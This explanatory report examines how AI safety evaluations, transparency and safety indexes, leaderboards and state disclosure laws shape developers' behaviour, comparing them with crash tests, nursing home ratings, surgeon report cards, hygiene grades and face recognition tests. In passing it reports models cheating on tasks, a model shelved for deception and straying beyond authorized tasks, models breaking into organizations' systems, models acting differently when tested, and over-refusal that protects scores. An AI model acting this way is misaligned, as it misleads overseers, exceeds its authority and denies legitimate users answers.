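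- SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received and whether the access was sufficient.
- It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, and discloses whether they did. It never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavorable findings.

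SecureBio keeps some tasks to itself, forbids developers to train on any of its tests, and gives them only summary results so that they can't target particular tasks. When the findings can be public, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, which makes it harder for the developer to quote only the flattering parts.

These rules deal with the most obvious ways a developer could buy a good result, but they can't make a developer invite an evaluator. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even when its fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

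Money from donors avoids some of this. The nonprofit Epoch AI relies mainly on donations, and its *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But Epoch AI has also taken money from developers. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch AI admits in *What is Epoch?* that it told only the contributors who asked about the funding. It now plans to tell all contributors and to name the funders of every benchmark it releases.

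### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety disclosure by the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation.

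Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, originally found that every policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help develop biological weapons. The companies commit to testing whether their models are approaching these thresholds. A buyer can learn from these policies what a company has promised to do about a dangerous model, but not how often the model on sale refuses harmful requests.

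Illinois goes further with a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. When the governor signed it in July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits. Audits should make it riskier for a company to misdescribe its safety work, but they won't necessarily help a buyer choose between two models, since the developers could pass their audits with different tests and thresholds.

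None of the three state laws appears to require developers to run the same safety tests or publish comparable scores. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Dave and colleagues note that it requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardized protocols. That would help buyers only if the developers also published the results in comparable form.

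The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against false claims under its power to pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The investigation doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to publish a score.

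The threat of such a case could make developers more careful about the safety claims they publish. It could also make them publish fewer, since a company that reports no result can't be accused of misreporting it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report problems in good faith.

The US government has also started a voluntary program that could produce more comparable results. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), the program tests every submitted model with the same measures on the same data, which no model has trained on, and publishes the results. It begins with three tasks. Developers that expect a poor score can choose not to submit their models.

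## Have safety rankings changed what AI developers do?

Public rankings have pushed some AI companies to publish more about themselves, including their safety practices. The evidence that rankings have led anyone to build a safer model is much weaker. Most of the direct evidence comes from two indexes that grade companies rather than models, because both have run for several editions. But their publishers changed the method between editions, and in the same years the companies faced new laws, lawsuits and bad press, any of which could explain a change.

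A good test would compare developers that an evaluator publicly named with similar developers it left out. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes an example from face recognition. An audit found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had gaps about as large as those it had found. Five companies is a small sample, but general progress in the technology should have helped all of them, so the public audit is the most likely explanation. There seems to be no equally clear comparison for safety rankings of language models.

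### Three editions of a transparency index

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Some questions are about safety, such as whether a developer tests for risks before release, and others are about training data, energy use or customers.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
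| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Source of the answers | Researchers' own search | Reports from all 14 developers | Reports from 7, researchers' search for 6 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

All eight developers scored in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one. The questions stayed the same, but in 2024 the researchers asked developers to submit the answers instead of looking for the answers themselves. About 14 points of the 2024 average came from information the developers had never published before. AI21 Labs gained 50 points with the same model as in 2023, so a new product can't explain the rise. The company released the first model card for that model and disclosed the carbon emissions from building the model.

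This is strong evidence that the index got developers to disclose more. It is weaker evidence that a bad score in 2023 was the reason, because the six newcomers in 2024 scored only one point less on average than the eight returning developers. If the earlier scores had driven the improvement, the newcomers should have been further behind. Perhaps developers disclosed more because someone asked them 100 specific questions and promised to publish the answers. The comparison isn't perfect, since the newcomers had also seen the 2023 results, and three of the six released open-weight models, whose developers tend to disclose more.

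Much of the gain seems to have disappeared by 2025, when Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. It is hard to say how much, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) deliberately made several questions harder in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, so a developer could have disclosed the same information as before and lost points. Some of the decline was real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

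Developers also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Evidently, neither company valued a high rank enough to defend it.

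The 2025 edition also allows a before-and-after comparison on identical questions, because the researchers sent each company its draft scores and gave it time to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 questions on average, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of the increase came from companies pointing out information that the researchers had missed. Still, the increase is good evidence that companies will work to raise a score when someone shows them which points they are missing and they can gain those points by adding a paragraph of text.

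Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to lead. This fits the theory that a minimum score motivates only those close to it, but the five companies could have ranked in the middle for many other reasons.

The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which may reflect pressure from buyers. Bommasani and colleagues report that some developers joined the 2024 edition because customers asked about transparency. This is the most direct evidence that buyers affect how developers respond to an index, but it concerns disclosure rather than model safety. However, one company declined to take part in 2025 on the grounds that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a business that sells to other businesses.

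### Four editions of safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers safety more directly. The institute says it wants to counter the commercial rewards for neglecting safety by "creating reputational pressure". The table gives each company's overall score out of 4.3, starting with the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
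|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Average of all companies graded | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
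| Average of the six in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The six companies graded in every edition have raised their scores since 2024, but most of the gain came between the first two editions, when the institute also revised its indicators. Of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, seven scored lower the second time and Meta scored higher.

Small changes in these scores mean little. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, and Z.ai's score has gone down, up and down again. The experts on the panel change between editions and choose their own weights, so some of this variation is probably noise. The December 2025 reviewers also gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content, so improvements of that kind can't be attributed to the index.

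### Advice that companies followed

The Future of Life Institute's recommendations are more informative than the averages, because each edition lists what each company should do next, and readers can check in later editions which companies followed the advice. The institute introduced the July 2025 list as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort".

The clearest case concerns whistleblowing policies, which set out how employees can report safety concerns and what protects them from retaliation. Of the companies the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2025, only OpenAI had a public policy. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs. By December, according to the institute, Anthropic had shared more details and promised a public version soon, and by July 2026 it had published one. Google DeepMind and Meta had taken only partial steps,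 such as describing their policies in the institute's survey, and xAI still had no public policy.

The order of events, with advice followed by a promise and then publication, suggests that the index helped. But only one of the four companies fully complied, and Anthropic had other reasons to comply. According to The Paypers, California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, took effect in January 2026 and also requires whistleblower protections. OpenAI's earlier decision to publish its policy is easier to attribute to the press, because it came only after journalists revealed that the company had restricted what former employees could say about it.

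Meta followed an easier piece of advice from the institute, which told it in December 2025 to share more information, including by completing the survey. Meta completed the survey for the next edition, and its grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, its largest gain in any domain. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and its grade in the same domain fell from C to D. The survey response is only one of the domain's ten indicators, so it can't account for all of either change, but a company can answer the survey without making its models any safer.

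Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the five companies' responses to the December survey a win for transparency. Five companies also responded in 2026, with Meta taking xAI's place, so participation hasn't grown.

Regulation better explains which companies have published safety frameworks, although the index may also have encouraged them to. In July 2025 the institute advised xAI to strengthen its draft framework and advised Zhipu AI and DeepSeek to publish one. By December, xAI and Meta had both published formal frameworks, although the July advice to Meta hadn't mentioned one. A year after the advice, Zhipu AI (by then Z.ai) and DeepSeek still had none, despite worse grades than xAI's.

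The Future of Life Institute itself notes that the companies with frameworks published or updated them as deadlines in American and European law approached. Those companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all American or American-owned. The law doesn't explain everything, because Mistral is based in the European Union and has no framework. The institute first graded Mistral in 2026 and ranked it last, so it is too early to know whether the ranking will lead the company to publish one.

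### Promises that companies dropped

The strongest evidence against a large effect is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or withdrew pledges to unilaterally stop development if their models became too dangerous, and did so while the institute was grading them. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, said Anthropic had once promised to pause unilaterally and now promises only to consider pausing if competitors do the same (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*).

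The grades gave these companies little reason to keep the pledges. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Yet Anthropic's overall score fell by only 0.01, and its framework grade rose from C+ to B-, so anyone who looked only at that grade would conclude that its commitments had become stronger. Meta's framework grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell slightly. Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the group and credited the company for outside reviews. These strengths apparently outweighed the broken promise.

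The press coverage was harsher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and mentioned Anthropic's first-place rank later. An index's findings can therefore put pressure even on a company that ranks well. It is too early to tell whether the coverage will lead companies to restore any of the pledges.

Praise hasn't reliably preserved good practices either. In July 2025 the institute commended Anthropic for not training on users' data and for running the only biological-risk trials with human participants, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. By December, Anthropic's latest risk assessment included no such trial, and the company had begun training on users' conversations by default. In July 2026 the reviewers found that no company had run a human trial on the model they were grading.

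These reversals suggest that other pressures were stronger than the index, though it may still have slowed the companies' retreat. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Krishan that people inside the companies feel trapped in a race and expect competitors to overtake them if they stop.

The same four companies dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, but the institute first made military use an indicator in the July 2026 edition. Until then, a company could drop its ban without losing points on a dedicated indicator.

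### Do models improve after a low rank?

There is even less evidence about the effects of ranking models. FAR.AI's leaderboard began on July 29, 2026, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The July results are only a baseline for measuring whether xAI and Google respond.

The two leaders' safeguards can't be a response to that leaderboard, because they predate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. The US government had also been scrutinizing both developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. Government scrutiny of this kind gives a company a much stronger reason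 to prevent misuse than its leaderboard ranking does.

Tests of later models from xAI and Google could help show whether the ranking changed what those developers do. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against, so a developer that cared about its rank could improve quickly. But FAR.AI also plans to make its standard more demanding as attacks evolve. Unless FAR.AI also keeps running the July attacks, a better-defended model could cost less to break in a later test than its predecessor did in July.

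Google's newer models still trailed OpenAI's in November 2026. On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt to get past the safeguards on chemical weapons was about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, the two tests measure different things, and Google may have narrowed the gap.

Differences between models' results can look like a trend where none exists. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon, whose report is dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%. That drop can't reasonably be credited to a ranking, because the two are different models from one family, released at almost the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, whose reports are dated the same day, also differ by 1.4% to 2.3% on chemical weapons. A fair comparison would have to follow the same tier of model across generations, on the same version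 of the test.

AILuminate's grades are also hard to compare over time, because most are relative to a reference that can change. If a developer halved its model's rate of rule-breaking answers and the reference rate also halved, the grade would stay the same. Someone studying how developers respond to the rankings would need the underlying rates.

MLCommons publishes the draft version of its jailbreak benchmark without naming the models. Anonymous results can't embarrass developers, so they could be a useful comparison for named results. If developers improved more on a test after MLCommons began naming their models, that would be evidence that publicity influences them.

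### Safety results as advertising

Developers have good commercial reasons to quote a favorable result, as Meta did with its Arena rank for Llama 4. Some already report scores on a few public safety benchmarks when they release a model, as Stanford HAI found for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The developers chose to report these scores, which are not safety leaderboard rankings.

Publishers make rankings and third-party test results easy for developers to use in marketing. Gray Swan offers a press kit for each model report, with charts, data and a logo, and it sells developers private test results to cite in their model cards. A developer that quotes these results presumably expects some readers to care about safety, but quoting them doesn't show that it changed the model to get them. Advertised results are also a biased sample, since developers will only want to quote good ones.

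One of the five benchmark developers that Li and colleagues interviewed said companies often develop and publicize safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and that a bad score has no clear consequences. In his view, companies mainly use scores to say that their products are fine.

### Decisions based on internal tests

The same interviews are evidence against a strong effect on safety work itself, since participants from industry based their safety decisions on internal methods rather than published benchmarks. Participants often didn't know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had built. One put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers adopted it. If developers were competing hard on published safety tests, the people who write the tests would probably have heard about it.

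The study is too small to settle the question. The researchers recruited its five participants through professional networks and social media. The participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not the weapons and cyberattack tests that several newer leaderboards use. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, before Artificial Analysis, FAR.AI and Arena launched their safety rankings. A company can also rely on internal tests for its decisions and still adjust a model to look good on a public one.

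AI developers can change their release plans over safety concerns without a ranking. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

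OpenAI's own standards are the simplest explanation for the delay, but the company may also have feared a bad result from outside testers. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems, and testers would soon have looked for similar behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra. No one has said publicly that this fear played a part. Delaying a major product costs far more than any of the changes that followed a bad grade in either index, such as filling in a survey or publishing a policy.

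OpenAI's decision to hold back a weaker model also makes it harder to measure progress from leaderboards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Gray Swan's tracker shows low rates of cheating and misuse for that model. A leaderboard of released models has no entry for the one OpenAI held back, so readers could credit the improvement to public testing, even though an internal test had already stopped the weaker model.

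## What happened in other industries when safety ratings guided purchases?

Safety ratings for cars, surgeons and restaurants are older than those for AI models, so researchers have had time to study how sellers respond. Sellers often improved what the ratings measured. But some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car hit in the crash test, some nursing homes probably exaggerated their own results, and heart surgeons shifted toward operating on healthier patients.

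### Car crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, crashes new cars and rates how well they protect the people inside. In 2012 it added a test that imitates a car's front corner hitting a tree or a pole. The car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, on the driver's side, so the impact bypasses the main front structure. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had since changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

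IIHS also ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side:

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

The crash pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but they also gave way much more on the passenger side. IIHS thinks the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only.

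Some of the difference between sides exists because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. But results from an older test, in which the barrier covers 40% of the front, suggest that incentives also mattered. When IIHS ran that test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the older test on the American passenger side. Only IIHS ran the newer test. Carmakers seem to have protected both sides when they expected tests on both, which fits the theory that sellers put their effort into what is measured.

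IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant faster improvements, since a car always has a driver but not always a passenger, so the carmakers weren't necessarily being cynical.

IIHS began rating passenger-side crash protection in 2017. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure on that side. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*), compared with one of seven in 2016. The rounds covered different models, so the comparison is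 only a rough measure of progress.

All these results come from crash tests. They are strong evidence that the ratings changed how companies build cars, but they don't measure how many injuries the changes prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar real crashes in cars with and without the new structures.

### Nursing home stars

The US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Government inspectors set the starting rating. In the years that researchers studied, the homes themselves supplied the data for two more ratings, on staffing and quality of care. Each five-star score on these two added a star to the home's overall rating, and each one-star score subtracted a star. An average home could therefore go from three stars to five based on data it reported itself.

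Star ratings affected which nursing homes people chose. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) cites a study that found one-star homes lost 8% of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6%. In the paper's own data on 1,219 Californian homes, three-star homes made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day and five-star homes made $16.88.

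Between 2009 and 2013, the share of these homes with four or five stars overall rose from about 35% to 55%. The self-reported ratings went up, while the inspection ratings stayed flat. The flat inspection ratings are only weak evidence that the self-reported ratings were inflated, because inspectors' stars are relative, and only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. If every home had improved equally, the inspection ratings would have stayed the same.

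Comparisons between homes are more convincing. Homes that reported good results should also have done well in inspections, but the correlation was only about 0.2 with the same year's inspection and −0.09 with the next year's. Among homes with five stars overall, those that had also earned five from inspectors averaged 2.4 patient complaints, while those that had risen from three averaged 4.1. Homes with the same inspection rating mostly had similar numbers of complaints whatever their overall rating, so the extra stars were of little use to families in predicting complaints.

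Honest reports could also disagree with inspections, because the two measure different things. To estimate how many homes inflated their results, Han and colleagues fitted a statistical model to homes that showed no sign of inflation. They flagged any other home whose rating was higher than the model could explain. This flagged 184 of 3,033 suspect yearly records (6%), or about 4% of all records. A looser cut-off flagged 12.5% of the suspect records. For-profit homes were more likely to be flagged, as were homes that stood to gain more money from extra stars.

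These are estimates, because the researchers never observed anyone cheating. If they are roughly right, only a minority of homes inflated their ratings outright, which can't account for most of the rise in ratings. The agency has since added payroll data to the staffing reports, which should make them harder to exaggerate.

### Surgeons' report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but they could adjust only for what was in the records. If two patients' records both list diabetes but a surgeon can see that one patient is much frailer, turning that patient away will improve the surgeon's rating.

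Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with the rest of the country. They looked at all elderly heart attack patients as well as those who had the surgery, because surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on affect only who is in the second group.

After New York and Pennsylvania introduced the report cards, their bypass patients were about 4% to 5% less sick than the trend in other states would predict, judging by the patients' hospital care in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons also did more bypasses, but all of the increase went to healthier patients.

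Outcomes got worse for sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose in one version of the analysis but not clearly in the other. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital spending went up for both groups.

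One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, where care is probably better. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Surgeons may have improved their work later, but the study ends too early to show whether they did.

Other researchers had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care. Most of them looked only at patients who had the surgery, and the death rate in that group can fall even if care doesn't improve, because surgeons stop operating on the riskiest patients. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients, though other surveys found little effect on decisions.

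### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years when a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in November 1997. Two months later, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores then rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. They also found that restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, although scores had not affected revenue before the county introduced grades.

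The main evidence that restaurant grades improved hygiene was the fall in illness. Inspection scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous, so Jin and Leslie used hospital data to rule this out. Their 2003 study became a standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

The illness result didn't hold up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added mandatory reports of illness. Southern California had had one of the state's largest recorded salmonella outbreaks, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch. Cases in Los Angeles peaked around 1994 and were still falling when grading began. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighboring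 Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. Applying the original method to the rest of Southern California produced the same "effect" of grading, even though no county there had changed its policy.

Jin and Leslie conceded that the rest of Southern California had followed the same pattern, but suggested that the grades' benefits might have spread beyond Los Angeles. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, replied that a spreading benefit should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. Illness fell across the whole region at once, and the decline had begun years before the grades, so the outbreak is a much better explanation.

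Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the other two findings, so there is still good evidence that grades influenced diners and raised scores. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. But without the illness result, the higher scores could again be due to more lenient inspection instead of cleaner kitchens.

Restaurant hygiene grades may still reduce illness elsewhere. Food Safety Magazine reports that after New York City introduced them in 2010, its salmonella rates fell by 5.3% a year, while the rest of the state saw no similar trend. However, this compares one city with the rest of its state, much as the Los Angeles study did.

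### Face recognition tests

The closest case to AI safety rankings is the face recognition testing at NIST, the US standards agency, because the products it rates are also AI systems. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on the same secret photographs and publishes the results. Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps the photographs secret even after an evaluation ends. By March 2026, its test of whether two photographs show the same person covered more than 350 algorithms.

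Truong and colleagues describe the face recognition benchmark results as widely used in government and the biometrics industry, but nobody seems to have measured how much a higher rank adds to sales. In his slides *Face Recognition* (2026), NIST's Patrick Grother appears to say that the benchmarks are not meant for certification or procurement. He also advises buyers to replace old algorithms regularly and to write contracts that allow it.

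The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that face recognition error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. In an example from Grother, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 both found a strong match.

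The gains in face recognition are very likely real, because vendors couldn't have memorized photographs they never saw. It is much less clear that NIST's testing caused them, because deep learning and far larger training sets transformed the field in the same years, and there is no group of similar, untested vendors to compare against.

Progress on differences between demographic groups is harder to judge. In December 2019, NIST published a study of these differences based on 18.27 million photographs. According to its summary, reproduced by Explore AI Ethics (2019), some developers had submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable differences in false matches. Other vendors therefore had proof that this was possible. NIST now lists these differences for each algorithm in *FRTE Demographics*, and at least one vendor, Idemia, has used its results in advertising. It announced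 that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups in some products. Grother's slides show one algorithm with a threshold set to falsely match two different people about once in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both were born in Poland, but 1 in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Figures for a single algorithm don't show whether differences have narrowed across the industry since 2019. Vendors can rank well on overall accuracy without narrowing them, because that ranking is based on how many matches an algorithm misses at a fixed overall false match rate.

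A good score is also weak evidence of how well a product will work outside the test conditions. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition by March 2026. In one case, police relied on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, from which no algorithm could be expected to identify someone reliably. The man they arrested spent 17 months in jail.

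### How similar are AI safety leaderboards?

| Rating | Can sellers see the test in advance? | Who supplies the data? | Can anyone check it against real harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crash tests | Yes, including which side the barrier hits | The evaluator | Yes, from crash records |
| Nursing home stars | They know what counts | Inspectors, and the homes themselves | Partly, from complaints |
| Surgeons' report cards | They know that deaths count | Hospitals, on patients whom surgeons agreed to treat | Yes, from medical records |
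| Hygiene grades | They know the rules but not the date | Inspectors | Partly, from reports of illness |
| Face recognition tests | They know the design but not the photographs | The evaluator | Partly, from known wrongful arrests |
| AI safety leaderboards | Often, unless the items are private | Usually the evaluator | Rarely |

Leaderboards that use public benchmarks resemble the crash tests. If AI developers respond as carmakers did, their models will become safer against the kinds of requests in the tests but may stay weak against others. Most safety benchmarks use single messages, so long conversations could be the equivalent of the unprotected passenger side. This kind of weakness matters more in AI than in cars because attackers look for it.

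The inflation in nursing home ratings is more relevant to the scores that AI vendors report themselves than to most safety leaderboards, which run their own tests. The surgeons' case is relevant even when the evaluator collects all the data. A developer usually can't choose which prompts its model gets, but over-refusal can protect the model's score while denying answers to people with legitimate questions, much as surgeons protected their ratings by turning away sicker patients. Some leaderboards measure over-refusal, whereas New York's report cards didn't count the patients whom surgeons turned away.

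AI safety leaderboards compare worst on the third feature. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, and California requires doctors and laboratories to report salmonella cases. There is no comparable count of crimes committed with a chatbot's help, and the attacks that worry evaluators most are rare. Even with good records, it took 16 years for anyone to publish a correction to the Los Angeles result. If misuse appeared to fall after a new AI ranking came out, researchers would need a long record of misuse from before the ranking, and a comparison with developers it didn't cover, to know whether the ranking was responsible.

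Even the comparison with NIST's face recognition tests has limits. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, whereas AI evaluators often have to send their questions to the developer. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, but people can disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful. Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which a car's frame can't do in a crash test.

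Buyers' motives differ too. People who choose a safer car or a cleaner restaurant are mostly protecting themselves and their families. A company that buys an AI model may never meet the people harmed when a stranger misuses it, so its interest in the safety score depends more on lawsuits, regulation and reputation. The extra revenue that Los Angeles restaurants earned from an A hygiene grade is thus a poor guide to how much a high safety rank would earn an AI developer.

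## Which ways of testing and ranking hold up when sales depend on them?

Evaluators have several methods for making a safety score harder to inflate or a ranking harder to misread, but each addresses only a particular problem. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, simulations and capability benchmarks, so any claim about how well these methods would work on a safety ranking that affects sales is largely inference.

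### Private questions with a public design

Private questions, like NIST's secret photographs, are hard to train on, but outsiders can't check the test. As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose hiding a benchmark's content (the prompts, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that combines the marks) and publishing its design, which covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does.

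The College Board, which runs the SAT for American college admissions, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Critics can therefore challenge the test without seeing next year's questions. A safety leaderboard that followed this example would need similar evidence that models with better scores do less harm in use. That evidence would be hard to produce because there are few good records of harm.

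Scale AI keeps the test sets for its SEAL leaderboards unpublished and excludes models that may already have been exposed to the prompts. It describes its methods, but because the test sets are secret, other researchers can't rerun the tests, examine a model's wrong answers or confirm that the questions stayed out of training data. The company also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that this data may resemble the test tasks and give Scale AI's customers an advantage, even if no question leaks.

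A publisher can let outsiders check some of its results by using both public and private questions, as Scale Labs does in its FORTRESS ranking. If the publisher reported the two scores separately, anyone could rerun the public part, and a model that did much better on that part would deserve a closer look. This comparison would work only if the two sets of questions were equally difficult.

Truong and colleagues' proposal would also hide the formula that combines the marks. That would make the ranking harder to game, but buyers couldn't tell how much over-refusal counts. For a ranking meant for buyers, it is probably better to publish the weights and hide only the questions and the marking details.

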